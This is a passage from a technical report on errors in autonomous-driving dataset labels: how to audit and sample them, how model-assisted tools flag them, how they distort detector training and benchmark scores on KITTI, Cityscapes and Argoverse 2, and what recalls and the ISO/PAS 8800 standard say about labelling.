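where m is the number of labels checked per scene and r is the correlation between errors in the same scene. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the factor is 3.9, and the auditor needs about 1,170 labels instead of 299.

Spreading the sample over more scenes reduces this number, but the auditor then has to get to know more scenes. The next table assumes that getting to know a scene takes two minutes and checking a label takes 10 seconds.

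| Labels checked per scene | Factor | Labels needed | Scenes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 299 | 299 | 10.8 h |
| 5 | 1.4 | 419 | 84 | 4.0 h |
| 30 | 3.9 | about 1,170 | 39 | 4.5 h |

Checking five labels per scene is the quickest option here, and it covers more than twice as many places and situations as checking 30 per scene. The customer has to estimate r from earlier audits. If r is 0.3 instead of 0.1, an audit that checks 30 labels per scene needs about 2,900 labels in total.

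### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A customer who receives a new batch of labels every week may only need to decide whether to accept it. One method for this is acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check deliveries of equipment. The customer sets an acceptable error rate, a higher unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision to allow in each case. These determine how many labels to inspect and how many of those can be wrong in an accepted batch.

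Take a plan that inspects 200 labels and accepts the batch if at most three are wrong. If errors are independent, it works like this:

| True error rate | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 1% |

The plan separates good batches from bad ones fairly well, but it could accept or reject a batch with a 2% error rate. A sharper distinction requires inspecting more labels.

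Inspecting labels one at a time can save work, because the auditor can stop as soon as the result is clear. If the first 20 labels include four errors, the auditor does not need to check the other 180. Klie and colleagues found that this approach can require up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with comparable guarantees.

Researchers tested acceptance sampling on two text datasets with known errors, drawing 1,000 random samples from each. In the first dataset, people had marked names in sentences, and 6.4% of the sentences contained an error. With error limits of 2% and 5%, the plans rejected almost every sample. A plan with a fixed sample size required 278 sentences, while a plan that could stop early needed 98 on average. The second dataset labels film reviews as positive or negative and has an error rate of 2.0%. With limits of 1% and 3%, the results were inconclusive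 because the true rate lay between them.

The mathematics also applies to driving data, but errors there are less likely to be independent. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend sampling whole images instead of single boxes. Neighbouring frames in a driving sequence are almost identical, so sampling whole scenes, or at least frames that are far apart, would be better still.

### Why "99% accurate" needs a unit

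Suppliers that promise 99% accuracy have to say what they are counting. If 1% of boxes are wrong, a frame has 30 boxes and errors are independent, the share of frames with at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

Although 99% of the boxes are right, only 74% of the frames are completely right. For 99% of the frames to be completely right, only about one box in 3,000 could be wrong.

The same promise could allow very different numbers of errors in the earlier example of a sequence with 200 frames, 20 objects and 4,000 cuboids.

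| Unit | What 99% allows |
|---|---|
| Cuboid | 40 wrong cuboids |
| Frame | 2 frames containing errors |
| Object track | 1 track containing errors in every five such sequences |

Forty wrong cuboids could be 40 brief errors spread over the sequence, or one pedestrian labelled with the wrong class for four seconds. The error rate is the same, so a contract that counts only cuboids treats them alike.

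The contract also has to define what counts as an error. A cuboid 20 cm out of place could pass under one supplier's tolerance and fail under another's. If the contract counts errors only in labels that exist, the supplier can leave many objects unlabelled and still meet its terms.

### Finding objects that have no box

An auditor who checks only existing boxes can't find missing ones. If labellers draw perfect boxes around 95 of 100 visible pedestrians, the auditor finds no errors, however many boxes they inspect. In the original Cityscapes labels, few classes were wrong, but about one visible object in nine was unlabelled.

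To measure the miss rate, the auditor has to draw random frames and search them for objects. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the sample is the objects the auditor finds, not existing labels. Searching also takes longer. Penquitt and colleagues report about 3.5 seconds to search one KITTI image for one class, or 24 seconds for all seven classes.

The auditor will overlook some objects too. If the auditor searches without seeing the existing labels, the overlap between the two sets gives a rough estimate of how many objects both people missed. Suppose the labeller marked 90 objects and the auditor finds 80, including 72 of the labeller's 90, or 80%. If the auditor also found 80% of all objects, there are 100 in total. Together they marked 98, which leaves about two that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because an object that is hard for one person to see is usually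 hard for the other.

### Letting a model choose what to review

Rechecking every frame of a large dataset is expensive. Reviewers can instead check only the places where a model's detections differ from the labels. If the model detects a truck where there is no label, either the model is wrong or the labeller missed a truck.

Kang and colleagues used rules learned from data to decide which differences between human labels and a lidar detector's output to review first. The detector marked objects in each frame, and software linked overlapping boxes into tracks and discarded any track that a person had already labelled. It scored the remaining tracks using the volumes and speeds that were common for each class in existing labels. A truck-sized object that moved at a normal speed went to the top of the reviewer's list. An object that changed size from frame to frame ranked near the bottom,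 since it was probably a false detection.

In a 15-second scene from the team's own data, the top ten suggestions for each class included 18 of the 24 missing tracks. In Lyft's dataset, 69% of the top ten suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% for a hand-written rule with its warnings in random order and 39% for the same rule with its warnings ordered by the detector's confidence. The gap was smaller on the team's own data, where the rule ordered by confidence reached 71% and the suggestions reached 76%. The Lyft figures cover only scenes in which the team had found errors, so reviewers would see more false alarms across a whole dataset.

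Another approach trains a model on artificial errors. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deleted some labels, changed the class of others and added labels where there was no object. A model then learned to find these changes from the image, the altered labels and another model's predictions. The project also found 459 real errors in Cityscapes. Random deletions only roughly imitate human mistakes, because people mostly overlook objects that are small or partly hidden.

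In *AutoVDC*, from Mercedes-Benz, a detector flags labels that differ from its predictions. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then checks whether each flagged label is wrong. General models from early 2025 were good at spotting wrong classes but not badly placed boxes. GPT-4.1 recognised 95% of the wrong classes it was shown and 59% of the shifted boxes. A smaller, specially trained model recognised 90% of the shifted boxes.

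When the team deliberately corrupted about 30% of the KITTI test labels, 94% of the labels flagged by the system with the specially trained model were wrong. On the original labels, only 39 of the 71 it flagged (55%) were wrong. False alarms make up a larger share of flags when there are fewer errors to find, so a result on a heavily corrupted dataset is a poor guide to how the tool will perform on a good one.

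### What an F1 of 59% means for a reviewer's day

The largest test on real errors is the 2026 benchmark by Penquitt and colleagues, which uses their new labels to check suggested label errors. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from their names, first marked everything that might be an object. Any detection without a matching label in the original dataset became a suggestion. Reviewing every suggestion would find nearly every error, but fewer than 2% of the suggestions in KITTI and Cityscapes were real errors.

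The order of review therefore matters most. The simplest method ranks detections by confidence, highest first, and the benchmark compares it with three specialised methods. ObjectLab combines confidence with a quality score for the whole image. MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether each detection is right. Loss inspection looks for places where the detector's output differs strongly from the label, as measured by the loss used in training.

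The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (here the share of suggestions that are real errors) and recall (the share of real errors among the suggestions):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method gets a high F1 only if most of its suggestions are right and it finds most of the errors. If every suggestion is right but the list contains only 10% of the errors, F1 is 18%. In the table, "clear errors" are errors on objects at least 40 pixels high whose class at least 80% of people agreed on.

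| Method | KITTI, all errors | Cityscapes, all errors | KITTI, clear errors | Cityscapes, clear errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 59% | 34% | 29% | 29% |
| ObjectLab | 37% | 30% | 25% | 24% |
| MetaDetect | 24% | 28% | 41% | 26% |
| Loss inspection | 23% | 26% | 7% | 16% |

Confidence performs best on both datasets when all errors are counted. MetaDetect performs better on the clear errors in KITTI, and those errors probably matter more to most customers.

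A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each suggestion would get through 2,160 of them in six hours.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 57% | 28% |
| Recall | 62% | 44% |
| Real errors found in a day | 1,220 | 610 |
| False alarms | 940 | 1,550 |
| Errors left in the same images | 740 | 780 |

Without ranking, a reviewer would find fewer than 40 errors in either dataset in the same day's work. Ranking by confidence is therefore very useful, even though it misses more than half of the errors in Cityscapes. A real project would probably do somewhat worse, because the benchmark sets each method's cut-off where F1 is highest, which requires knowing the errors in advance.

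The choice of detector can matter more than the ranking method. When Penquitt and colleagues replaced Grounding DINO with Cascade R-CNN, a detector they had trained on each dataset, the F1 for confidence on KITTI fell from 59% to 29%. Even reviewing every suggestion would have found only 62% of the errors. The detector may have learned from KITTI's labels to ignore the objects that the labellers left out. *AutoVDC* has the same weakness, because a detector can learn any consistent error in the labels, and its output then matches the labels, leaving no difference to flag.

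Reviewers also can't use a list of suspect labels to estimate a dataset's overall error rate. On KITTI, 57% of the suggestions were real errors, but that share is higher than the dataset's error rate because the method selects labels that are likely to be wrong. Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling to estimate the overall rate. After correcting the suspect labels, a team still needs a random audit to estimate how many errors remain.

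## How do label errors affect trained models and their test scores?

A detector learns to predict what labellers would mark, which is not always what is there. Errors in the training labels therefore do the most harm when they follow a pattern the model can learn.

Suppose labellers place cuboids 30 cm too far forward half the time and 30 cm too far back the other half, and nothing in the recording shows which it will be. A model that minimises the squared distance to the labels does best by predicting their average, which is the correct position. With enough data, such a model approaches

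predicted position = true position + average label error for similar-looking objects

Random errors make the second term shrink towards zero, while an offset that all the labels share stays in full.

Even random errors make a trained model somewhat worse. During training, many detectors compare candidate boxes with each label and treat those that overlap it enough as the object and the rest as background. If a labeller shifts a pedestrian's cuboid by 20 cm, its overlap (IoU) with a perfectly placed candidate drops to 0.5, and the detector may learn to treat that candidate as background. The same shift hardly matters for a car because a car is much larger.

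Training methods that tolerate label errors usually need many good labels. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) describes a case with no good labels. If a team draws boxes on images from one of a drone's two cameras and reuses them for the other camera's images, every box is out of place. Radar labels copied from lidar could have the same problem if the two sensors are badly aligned.

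### How a missing label becomes "background"

Missing labels can do more harm because a detector also learns from the areas without boxes. *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, by Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, explains that when only some objects of a class have boxes, the rest serve as examples of what not to detect. Each time the detector proposes an unlabelled pedestrian, training lowers its confidence.

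How far the confidence falls depends on m, the share of similar objects that have no label. If the model gives such objects a confidence of p, the standard training loss is on average

−(1 − m) ln p − m ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 1 − m. If 10% of pedestrians of a certain kind have no label, the model will be about 90% confident when it sees one, which hardly matters. If 60% have no label, its confidence will be about 40%. A developer who keeps only detections above 50% then loses all pedestrians of this kind.

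A dataset can have a low miss rate overall but a high one for a particular kind of object. In the KITTI training images, relabelling raised the number of sitting people from 182 to 801, so only about 23% of them originally had a label. A model that could not distinguish the labelled sitting people from the unlabelled ones would be about 23% confident when it detected a sitting person. Its actual confidence may be higher, because developers can exclude KITTI's "don't care" regions from training.

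Omissions spread evenly over all objects affect AP much less, because they shrink every confidence by the same factor and AP depends only on how the detections rank by confidence.

Wrong class labels do more harm when they are concentrated in one class than when they are spread evenly. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and 55% of the trucks are mislabelled. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, each gets about 6% of the trucks, and "truck" is still the most common label at 45%. If all the wrong labels are "bus", the model learns to call trucks buses. *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025) tests only evenly spread errors, although it describes confusion between similar classes as more realistic. Such tests probably make models look more robust than they are.

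### Removing, shifting and adding boxes

Researchers test the effect of label errors by adding known errors to the labels and measuring how much a model's average precision (AP) falls. In Agnew and colleagues' experiments on camera images, wrong classes and missing objects did more harm than inaccurate positions.

In their work on artificial errors, Penquitt and colleagues similarly write that models may tolerate small position errors, while missing or wrongly classed objects can seriously disrupt learning. But they also cite a study in which noisy box positions made leading detectors worse, and they add that larger models are more likely to memorise wrong labels. Noisy positions also matter for automatic labels, which Bär, Uhrig and colleagues (2023) study in *A Novel Benchmark for Refinement of Noisy Localization Labels in Autolabeled Datasets*.

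The closest recent lidar experiment is in *FIND* (2026), which presents a method for adapting a detector to new surroundings while it is in use. The method uses the detector's own boxes to decide which parts of the point cloud to learn from. To test how sensitive the method is to errors in these boxes, the team removed 10% of them, shifted boxes, or added 10% false ones. The table shows by how many points each change lowered AP for cars.

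| Change to the boxes | Trained on nuScenes, adapted to KITTI | Trained on Waymo, adapted to a degraded KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% removed | 2.58 | 1.60 |
| Shifted | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 10% false boxes added | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Missing boxes did the most harm in both tests, as theory would suggest. But the results are little help in estimating how much worse a detector performs when labellers miss 10% of the objects. A model produced the boxes, and they were used only to adapt a detector that had already learned from a complete set of human labels.

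There seem to be no published experiments of this kind for radar. Popov and colleagues deleted vehicle labels that had too few radar detections, to avoid teaching the model to report vehicles that the radar could not see. This addresses the reverse of the missing-label problem, and they did not report how much the deletion improved AP.

### Retraining on corrected labels

Artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make. A more realistic test is to correct a dataset, train the same model once on the old labels and once on the new ones, and compare the results. But the comparison needs test labels, which also come in an old and a new version.

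Ma and colleagues had professional labellers redo five object classes in about 80,000 COCO photographs and 5,000 from Open Images, then trained and tested models on all four combinations of old and new labels. The labellers followed detailed guidelines, and inspectors checked 30% to 60% of their work. The new labels contain 44% more boxes for COCO and 47% more for Open Images, partly because the new rules no longer allowed one box around a whole crowd.

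The scores for one detector, Faster R-CNN, show why all four combinations are necessary.

| Training labels | Test labels | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| New | Old | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Old | New | 30.9 | 42.6 |
| New | New | 32.7 | 46.5 |

Training on the new labels improved the COCO model's score on the new test labels by 1.8 points, from 30.9 to 32.7. The score in the last row is still 2.5 points lower than in the first row because the new test was harder, not because better labels made the model worse.

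Penquitt and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with three detectors on their relabelled datasets. The next table gives the range of changes in AP from training on corrected labels instead of the originals.

| Dataset | Detectors | Scored on original labels | Scored on corrected labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, five classes | 4 | −2.0 to −0.2 | −0.6 to +1.8 | Ma and colleagues |
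| Open Images, five classes | 5 | −4.4 to −3.2 | +1.3 to +3.9 | Ma and colleagues |
| Pascal VOC | 3 | −2.7 to +0.1 | +0.3 to +1.8 | Penquitt and colleagues |
| Cityscapes | 3 | −0.5 to +0.7 | +0.4 to +1.5 | Penquitt and colleagues |
| KITTI | 3 | −44.0 to −36.3 | +27.5 to +34.1 | Penquitt and colleagues |

Models usually score highest when the test labels follow the same rules as the labels they were trained on. A higher score on corrected labels can therefore mean that the model finds objects better, or only that it has learned where the new labellers draw their boxes. Penquitt and colleagues point out that an independent comparison would need a third set of labels or a different task.

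Cityscapes comes closest to isolating the effect of missing labels, because its relabelled training set keeps the original boxes and mainly adds objects, so the labelling rules changed little. The training set grew by 5.7%, mostly from added bicycles and cars, and the three detectors gained an average of 1.0 AP point on the corrected test labels. This benefit is plausible but small, and each result appears to come from a single training run. Repeating a run can easily change AP by a few tenths of a point.

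### Why the results differ so much

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the test labels. On Open Images, all five detectors lost more than three points when trained on the corrected labels and tested on the old ones. A team with only the old test set would have concluded that its corrections had made the model worse.

The type of error also matters. When an experiment deletes boxes at random, near and far objects both lose labels, so the model can still learn from similar objects that kept theirs. But real labellers mostly miss small or partly hidden objects, so the model sees few labelled examples of them.

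Random errors should also matter less in a large dataset. Consistent with this, the new labels helped more on the 5,000 Open Images photographs than on the 80,000 from COCO. But dataset size may not be the reason, because the two projects had different guidelines and the Open Images detectors had already been trained on COCO. The Open Images test set also had only about 500 photographs.

### A better detector can get a lower score

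Errors in test labels can make the worse of two detectors score higher. Suppose 100 pedestrians are visible but only 80 are labelled. Detector A finds 95% of both the labelled and the unlabelled pedestrians. Detector B has learned to ignore the kinds of pedestrian that labellers tend to leave out. Neither detector mistakes anything else for a pedestrian.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
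| Labelled pedestrians found | 76 | 76 |
| Unlabelled pedestrians found | 19 | 0 |
| Measured precision | 80% | 100% |
| Measured recall | 95% | 95% |
| True recall | 95% | 76% |

Detector B gets the better score, although it misses 24 pedestrians and detector A misses only 5. With complete labels, A would score higher. This problem is most likely when B was trained on labels with the same gaps as the test labels.

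Even a perfect detector can't get a perfect score on a test set with missing labels. If a share m of the visible objects has no label and the detector assigns them all the same confidence, its precision can't exceed 1 − m. At the 11.1% miss rate of the original Cityscapes labels, its average precision (AP) would be about 0.89.

*HilDA* (2026) describes the same problem in lidar data. Its model first trains on unlabelled recordings, so it has less chance to learn labellers' habits. In several example scenes, the model's predictions differed from the test labels, apparently because the labels were missing or inconsistent. The team concludes that test scores may understate real progress, but it did not count how often such cases occurred.

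### Scoring six detectors again

Penquitt and colleagues measured how label errors affect test scores on real datasets by scoring six detectors against both the original and the corrected labels. Three were trained on each dataset's original training labels. The other three were "open-vocabulary" detectors, which find objects from their class names. These had no further training on the dataset. KITTI does not publish its test labels, so the team used 1,497 of the labelled images as a test set. The corrected labels include only objects for which at least 80% of people agreed on the class.

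| Detector | Trained on KITTI's labels | AP, original labels | AP, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | No | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The team concludes that "model rankings remain largely stable" across its four datasets, and a simple count supports this. Six detectors make 15 pairs per dataset, or 60 in total. The order stays the same in 50 pairs and reverses in nine, and one pair ends in a tie.

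In seven of the nine reversals, an open-vocabulary detector overtakes one trained on the dataset's own labels, and the opposite never happens. The other two are swaps between YOLOv8-L and RT-DETR-L, which were less than a point apart on the original labels. On KITTI, Grounding DINO moves from fourth place to first, ahead of all three detectors trained on KITTI. On Cityscapes, it moves from fourth to second.

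The rankings are therefore fairly stable among detectors trained in the same way. Ma and colleagues' results support this, since their detectors trained on the old labels kept almost the same order on the new test labels. But a developer who uses the original KITTI labels to check whether a general model can replace one trained on KITTI could get the wrong answer.

### How much of KITTI's drop comes from different rules?

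YOLOv8-L lost 48 points on KITTI without any change to the model. The missing labels can explain only part of this.

The cause is easier to examine with the larger set of corrected labels, which includes every object whose class more than half of people agreed on. YOLOv8-L scores 22.9 on this set. On average over KITTI's seven classes, there are 60% as many original test labels as corrected ones. If the corrections had only added objects and YOLOv8-L found none of the added ones, its recall would fall to 60% of its old value and its precision would stay the same, so its AP would also fall to about 60% of its old value. AP would fall less if the model found any of the added objects.

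| YOLOv8-L on KITTI | Original labels | Estimate if objects were only added | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, average over IoU thresholds | 74.7 | 45 | 22.9 |
| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 93.5 | 56 | 42.6 |
| AP at an IoU of 0.75 | 84.2 | 51 | 21.8 |

By this estimate, additional objects explain at most 30 of the 52 points lost, so at least 22 must have another cause. The gap is largest when a match requires an IoU of 0.75, which suggests that the new boxes' edges are in different places. Grounding DINO's results also suggest this. On the larger set, its AP rises only from 51.3 to 51.9 at an IoU of 0.5, but from 29.5 to 38.3 at 0.75. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that it gained because objects it was already detecting now have labels. That probably helped, but the new boxes also fit its output better.

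Few large objects lacked a label, yet on the stricter set of corrected labels, YOLOv8-L's AP for large objects falls from 77.5 to 41.9, while Grounding DINO's rises from 36.2 to 67.5.

The team did not have KITTI's original labelling rules, so it wrote its own after studying the existing labels. Some of the differences may come from this. The additional objects may also be partly due to different rules, since most of them are in KITTI's "don't care" regions.

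Penquitt and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting, meaning that the detectors trained on KITTI adapted too closely to its labels and learned the real task less well. The detectors did learn KITTI's labelling rules, but the drop does not mean that YOLOv8-L finds only a third as many cars as its original score suggested. The model scores well on labels that follow the rules it was trained on and badly on labels that follow the other set. When the team trained it on the corrected labels instead, its score rose by 27.5 points on those labels and fell by 43.4 on the originals.

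AP also gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. Sitting people make up 1.7% of the corrected test labels but count for a seventh of the AP. Their number rose from 40 to 229, so a change in how labellers treat this one class can noticeably alter the overall score.

The "person" class in Ma and colleagues' study shows the effect of labelling rules even more clearly. Under their COCO guideline, every person had to be labelled, including reflections, photographs and small visible body parts. Their Open Images guideline excluded these and recommended at most 15 boxes per class in an image. When Faster R-CNN was trained on the old labels, testing it on the new labels instead of the old ones lowered its AP for people from 51.6 to 37.6 on COCO and raised it from 17.6 to 39.8 on Open Images.

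Corrected labels can also make a test easier. On Cityscapes, YOLOv8-L's score rose from 38.1 to 44.4 with corrected labels that left out doubtful objects. It scored 40.6 when the corrected labels included all objects that more than half of people agreed on, so 3.8 of the 6.3 points came from leaving out the doubtful ones. Because the two sets of labels cover different objects, benchmark creators should state which objects they count.

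### Moving the cuboids in Argoverse 2

Misplaced labels, like missing ones, can change a detector's test score by more than the difference between two detectors. Justo Miro and colleagues measured how far cuboids were out of place in Argoverse 2, then tested how errors of that size affect a lidar detector's score. They left VoxelNeXt, a published detector, unchanged and moved the test labels at random, with a standard deviation of about 45 cm along the direction of travel and 18 cm sideways.

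| Detector | Test labels | AP | Average position error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNeXt | Original | 30.5 | 0.46 m | 23.0 |
| FSD, the previous best | Original | 28.2 | – | 22.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | Moved | 26.0 | 0.65 m | 18.7 |

Moving the labels lowered VoxelNeXt's AP by 4.5 points, almost twice its 2.3-point lead over FSD. Its combined score, which also counts errors in position, size and heading, fell by 4.3 points, and its lead on that score was only 0.3 points. A lead this small is little evidence that VoxelNeXt is the better model if the labels are as inaccurate as the team estimates.

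But the experiment does not show that FSD is the better detector, because the team did not score FSD on the moved labels. It would presumably have lost points too, and VoxelNeXt might have stayed ahead.

The added errors are also probably too large to represent the dataset as a whole, because the team measured them only on moving objects in fast traffic. The experiment added them to labels that already contained errors, so it did not measure what VoxelNeXt would score on correct labels.

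More importantly, the added errors were random, whereas the real ones are largely systematic. No detector can predict a random shift, so random errors lower every detector's score. But a detector can learn a systematic offset from the training labels, which can raise its score when the test labels share that offset. Correcting only the test labels would then lower the score.

Justo Miro and colleagues expect errors in the training labels to reduce real-world performance by a similar amount, but they did not retrain any model to test this. A test would require correcting the complete dataset, retraining several detectors and scoring them all on the corrected labels, which they leave to future work.

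## Can label errors make a vehicle unsafe?

A label error can contribute to a crash, but only if several safeguards fail. The error has to change what the model learns and go unnoticed in testing. Then the software that combines detections over time and across sensors has to miss the model's resulting mistake, and the vehicle has to do something dangerous because of it. Researchers have mostly studied training and testing, and they know much less about what happens afterwards on the road.

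### From a wrong label to a collision

If labellers usually leave out people who are sitting down, as in KITTI, a model can learn to ignore someone sitting on a kerb, and a test set with the same gap will not reveal this failure.

However, the vehicle has a tracker that links detections from successive frames and can bridge a short run of misses. Whether this helps depends on how the misses are spread, as a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, illustrates. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) requires a camera-based detector to find stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

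A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames a second. If a detector finds 95% of signs and its misses are random, it overlooks each sign in about three of those frames, which hardly matters because the tracker can link the detections in the other frames. But a detector can also reach 95% by missing the same sign out of 20 in every frame, which leaves the tracker no detections of that sign to link. Labellers could cause this second pattern by consistently leaving out signs that are partly covered by branches.

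Other sensors can help if they fail on different objects. Suppose two sensors each miss 5% of objects. If their misses are independent, only 0.25% of objects are missed by both. If a shared gap in the labels makes both miss the same 1% of objects, that share rises to about 1.2%. Shared gaps are a particular risk for radar models whose labels come from lidar. However, lidar or radar can also detect that something solid is in the way without identifying it, which protects against some of these errors.

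Whether a late detection causes a collision depends on distance and speed. A car at 50 km/h that responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. If a label error causes the car to detect a pedestrian at 40 metres instead of 60, the car can still stop in time. If it detects the pedestrian only at 15 metres, it hits them at about 35 km/h.

| What has to happen | Evidence |
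|---|---|
| The model learns the error | Good: experiments with altered and corrected labels |
| The test does not reveal it | Good: models can score well on labels that share their errors |
| Tracking and other sensors do not correct it | Mostly reasoning, as in the examples above |
| The vehicle acts on it, and no driver intervenes in time | Practitioners' warnings, and crashes after perception errors of unknown origin |

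Saeeda and colleagues write that the effect of labelling errors on system performance "remains insufficiently understood". The experts who reviewed their list considered systematic wrong labels, vague instructions and missing rare cases the most damaging problems. This is informed opinion, and it does not measure how often such problems lead to unsafe driving. To measure that, a team could train one model on the original labels and another on corrected labels, run the complete driving software with each model in the same simulated traffic, and compare the collisions.

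### Why AP is a poor measure of danger

Average precision (AP) doesn't account for where an object is or whether the vehicle is about to hit it. If a test set contains 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians, missing a parked car 100 metres away lowers recall for cars by 0.1 percentage points, and missing a pedestrian directly ahead lowers recall for pedestrians by the same amount.

AP also treats every frame separately. Missing one pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames (two seconds at 10 frames per second) lowers the score about as much as missing 20 pedestrians in one frame each. A tracker can probably bridge the single-frame gaps, but the two-second gap could end in a collision.

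Some errors that lower AP a lot are fairly harmless. Suppose a detector has learned the timing error in lidar labels and places a car that is 60 metres ahead 0.9 metres too far forward. The distance is wrong by 1.5%, which would hardly change how the vehicle behind should drive. But if the car is 4.5 metres long, the predicted cuboid's overlap (IoU) with the correct one is only 0.67. KITTI requires 0.7, so this counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

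Hawkins' example shows that safety requirements are hard to turn into an AP target. The detector must find signs in 95% of frames and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. It must also rarely report signs that aren't there, because unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions. Hawkins combines these three requirements into a minimum AP of 0.90 and points out that the developer has to justify this threshold.

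That justification is needed because a detector can pass the AP test without meeting the original requirement. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, draws perfect boxes around them and never reports a false one has an AP of 0.90, which is enough to pass, but it misses 10% of the signs. If all the test signs are within 80 metres, that is twice as many as the original requirement allows. The position requirement has a similar problem, because IoU measures the overlap of boxes in the image, not metres on the road.

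Errors in the test labels can also determine whether a detector passes. If signs went unlabelled as often as objects did in the original Cityscapes data, even a perfect detector would fall just short of 0.90.

### Do recalls name labelling as a cause?

Public descriptions of six US recalls cover what the vehicle or its software did wrong, but do not attribute the problem to labels or training data. The table's entries for Cruise, Waymo and Zoox are based on copies of summaries from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator: *Software may cause improper ads response* (2022), *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) and *Recall 25E019000*. The Pony.ai entry is based on Drive Tesla Canada's *Pony.ai recalls self-driving software for its test fleet following crash last year*, and the Tesla entry on SAE International's *Tesla's FSD Recall Impacts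 AV Industry* (2023).

| Company and year | Described problem | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2022 | A diagnostic check could wrongly report a location mismatch | Planning |
| Cruise, 2022 | Wrong prediction of another vehicle's path during some left turns | Prediction |
| Tesla, 2023 | Unsafe driving in several common situations | Not specified |
| Waymo, 2024 | Wrong prediction of a towed vehicle's movement | Prediction |
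| Zoox, 2025 | Unexpected hard braking near motorcyclists and cyclists | Not specified |
| Rivian, 2025 | A slow vehicle classified wrongly | Perception |

The Rivian recall comes closest to a labelling problem. It covered 24,214 vehicles with a hands-free driving system for highways, according to Claims Journal (2025). TFLcar's *Rivian Recalls More Than 24,000 Vehicles to Address Highway Assist Software Malfunction* reports that an R1S was using the system in stop-and-go traffic when the software misclassified an object at very low speed, and a crash followed. Rivian fixed the defect with a software update. Wrong class labels could have caused the misclassification, but so could too few training examples of slow vehicles or a programming error.

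If a recall report doesn't mention labels, that is only weak evidence that they played no part, partly because manufacturers write the reports themselves, as NHTSA's *2025 annual recalls report* (2026) explains. A manufacturer can describe a defect as a wrong prediction and fix it without publishing why the model made that prediction. For example, Zoox said it had evaluated the root cause of its incidents, but its statement quoted in The Robot Report lists the remedies and not the cause.

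Reports from test drives have the same limitation. A disengagement occurs when an automated system hands over control or a test driver takes over. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) describes a study that attributed 24% of disengagements with a known cause to prediction, 21% to planning and 17% to perception. These categories identify which function fell short but not why, so the 17% doesn't show how often label errors were to blame. Label errors could also have contributed to the prediction failures, because prediction models can learn from labelled tracks.

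An outside investigator would find it hard to trace a crash to label errors. They would need the training recordings, the original labels and the labelling guideline, all of which companies usually keep confidential. Even after finding wrong labels, the investigator would have to correct them, retrain the model and replay the crash recording to see whether the new model recognised the object.

Six recalls are also very few. Suppose label errors contributed to one recall in five, and the public description mentioned them in a quarter of those cases. Each recall would then have a 5% chance of naming labels, and the chance that none of the six did would be

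0.95⁶ = 0.74

Recall summaries would most likely not mention label errors even if such errors were fairly common. Crash investigations can be more detailed than recall summaries, so the recalls do not show whether investigators have ever identified label errors as a cause.

### What safety standards ask of labels

The most directly relevant standard is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related AI systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024).

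Hawkins lists the ISO document's main requirements for data. Developers must define a lifecycle for each dataset, from collection to maintenance, and analyse which flaws in the data could violate a safety requirement. They must then specify countermeasures and be able to trace each dataset requirement back to a safety requirement. None of these requirements contains a number. The final draft that ISO put to a vote has a section on the role of quantitative targets, but any target for a particular system must still be based on that system's risks.

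In the stop-sign example, the developer starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, derives the detector's requirements from it, and then writes rules for the data. One rule is that each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developer trains the labellers and checks a random sample of the boxes. But the example doesn't specify how many boxes in the sample may be wrong, so an auditor has no basis for accepting or rejecting the dataset.

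It does include a useful safeguard by having people who did not help develop the model create the final test set. They are less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes, but may still do so if they use the same labelling guideline or the same flawed lidar data.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), by a team at the chip maker Qualcomm, describes existing standards as high-level guidance and proposes measurable requirements. One example requires at least 10,000 images for segmentation, all fully annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have annotations.

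The example test compares the number of annotated images with the total, so it catches images that nobody has labelled. An image in which labellers marked only nine of ten pedestrians could still pass unless someone checked its contents. The paper also recommends safety analyses that can look for labelling errors. In one method, analysts apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset and ask what hazard would follow, for instance if it contained no pedestrians at night.

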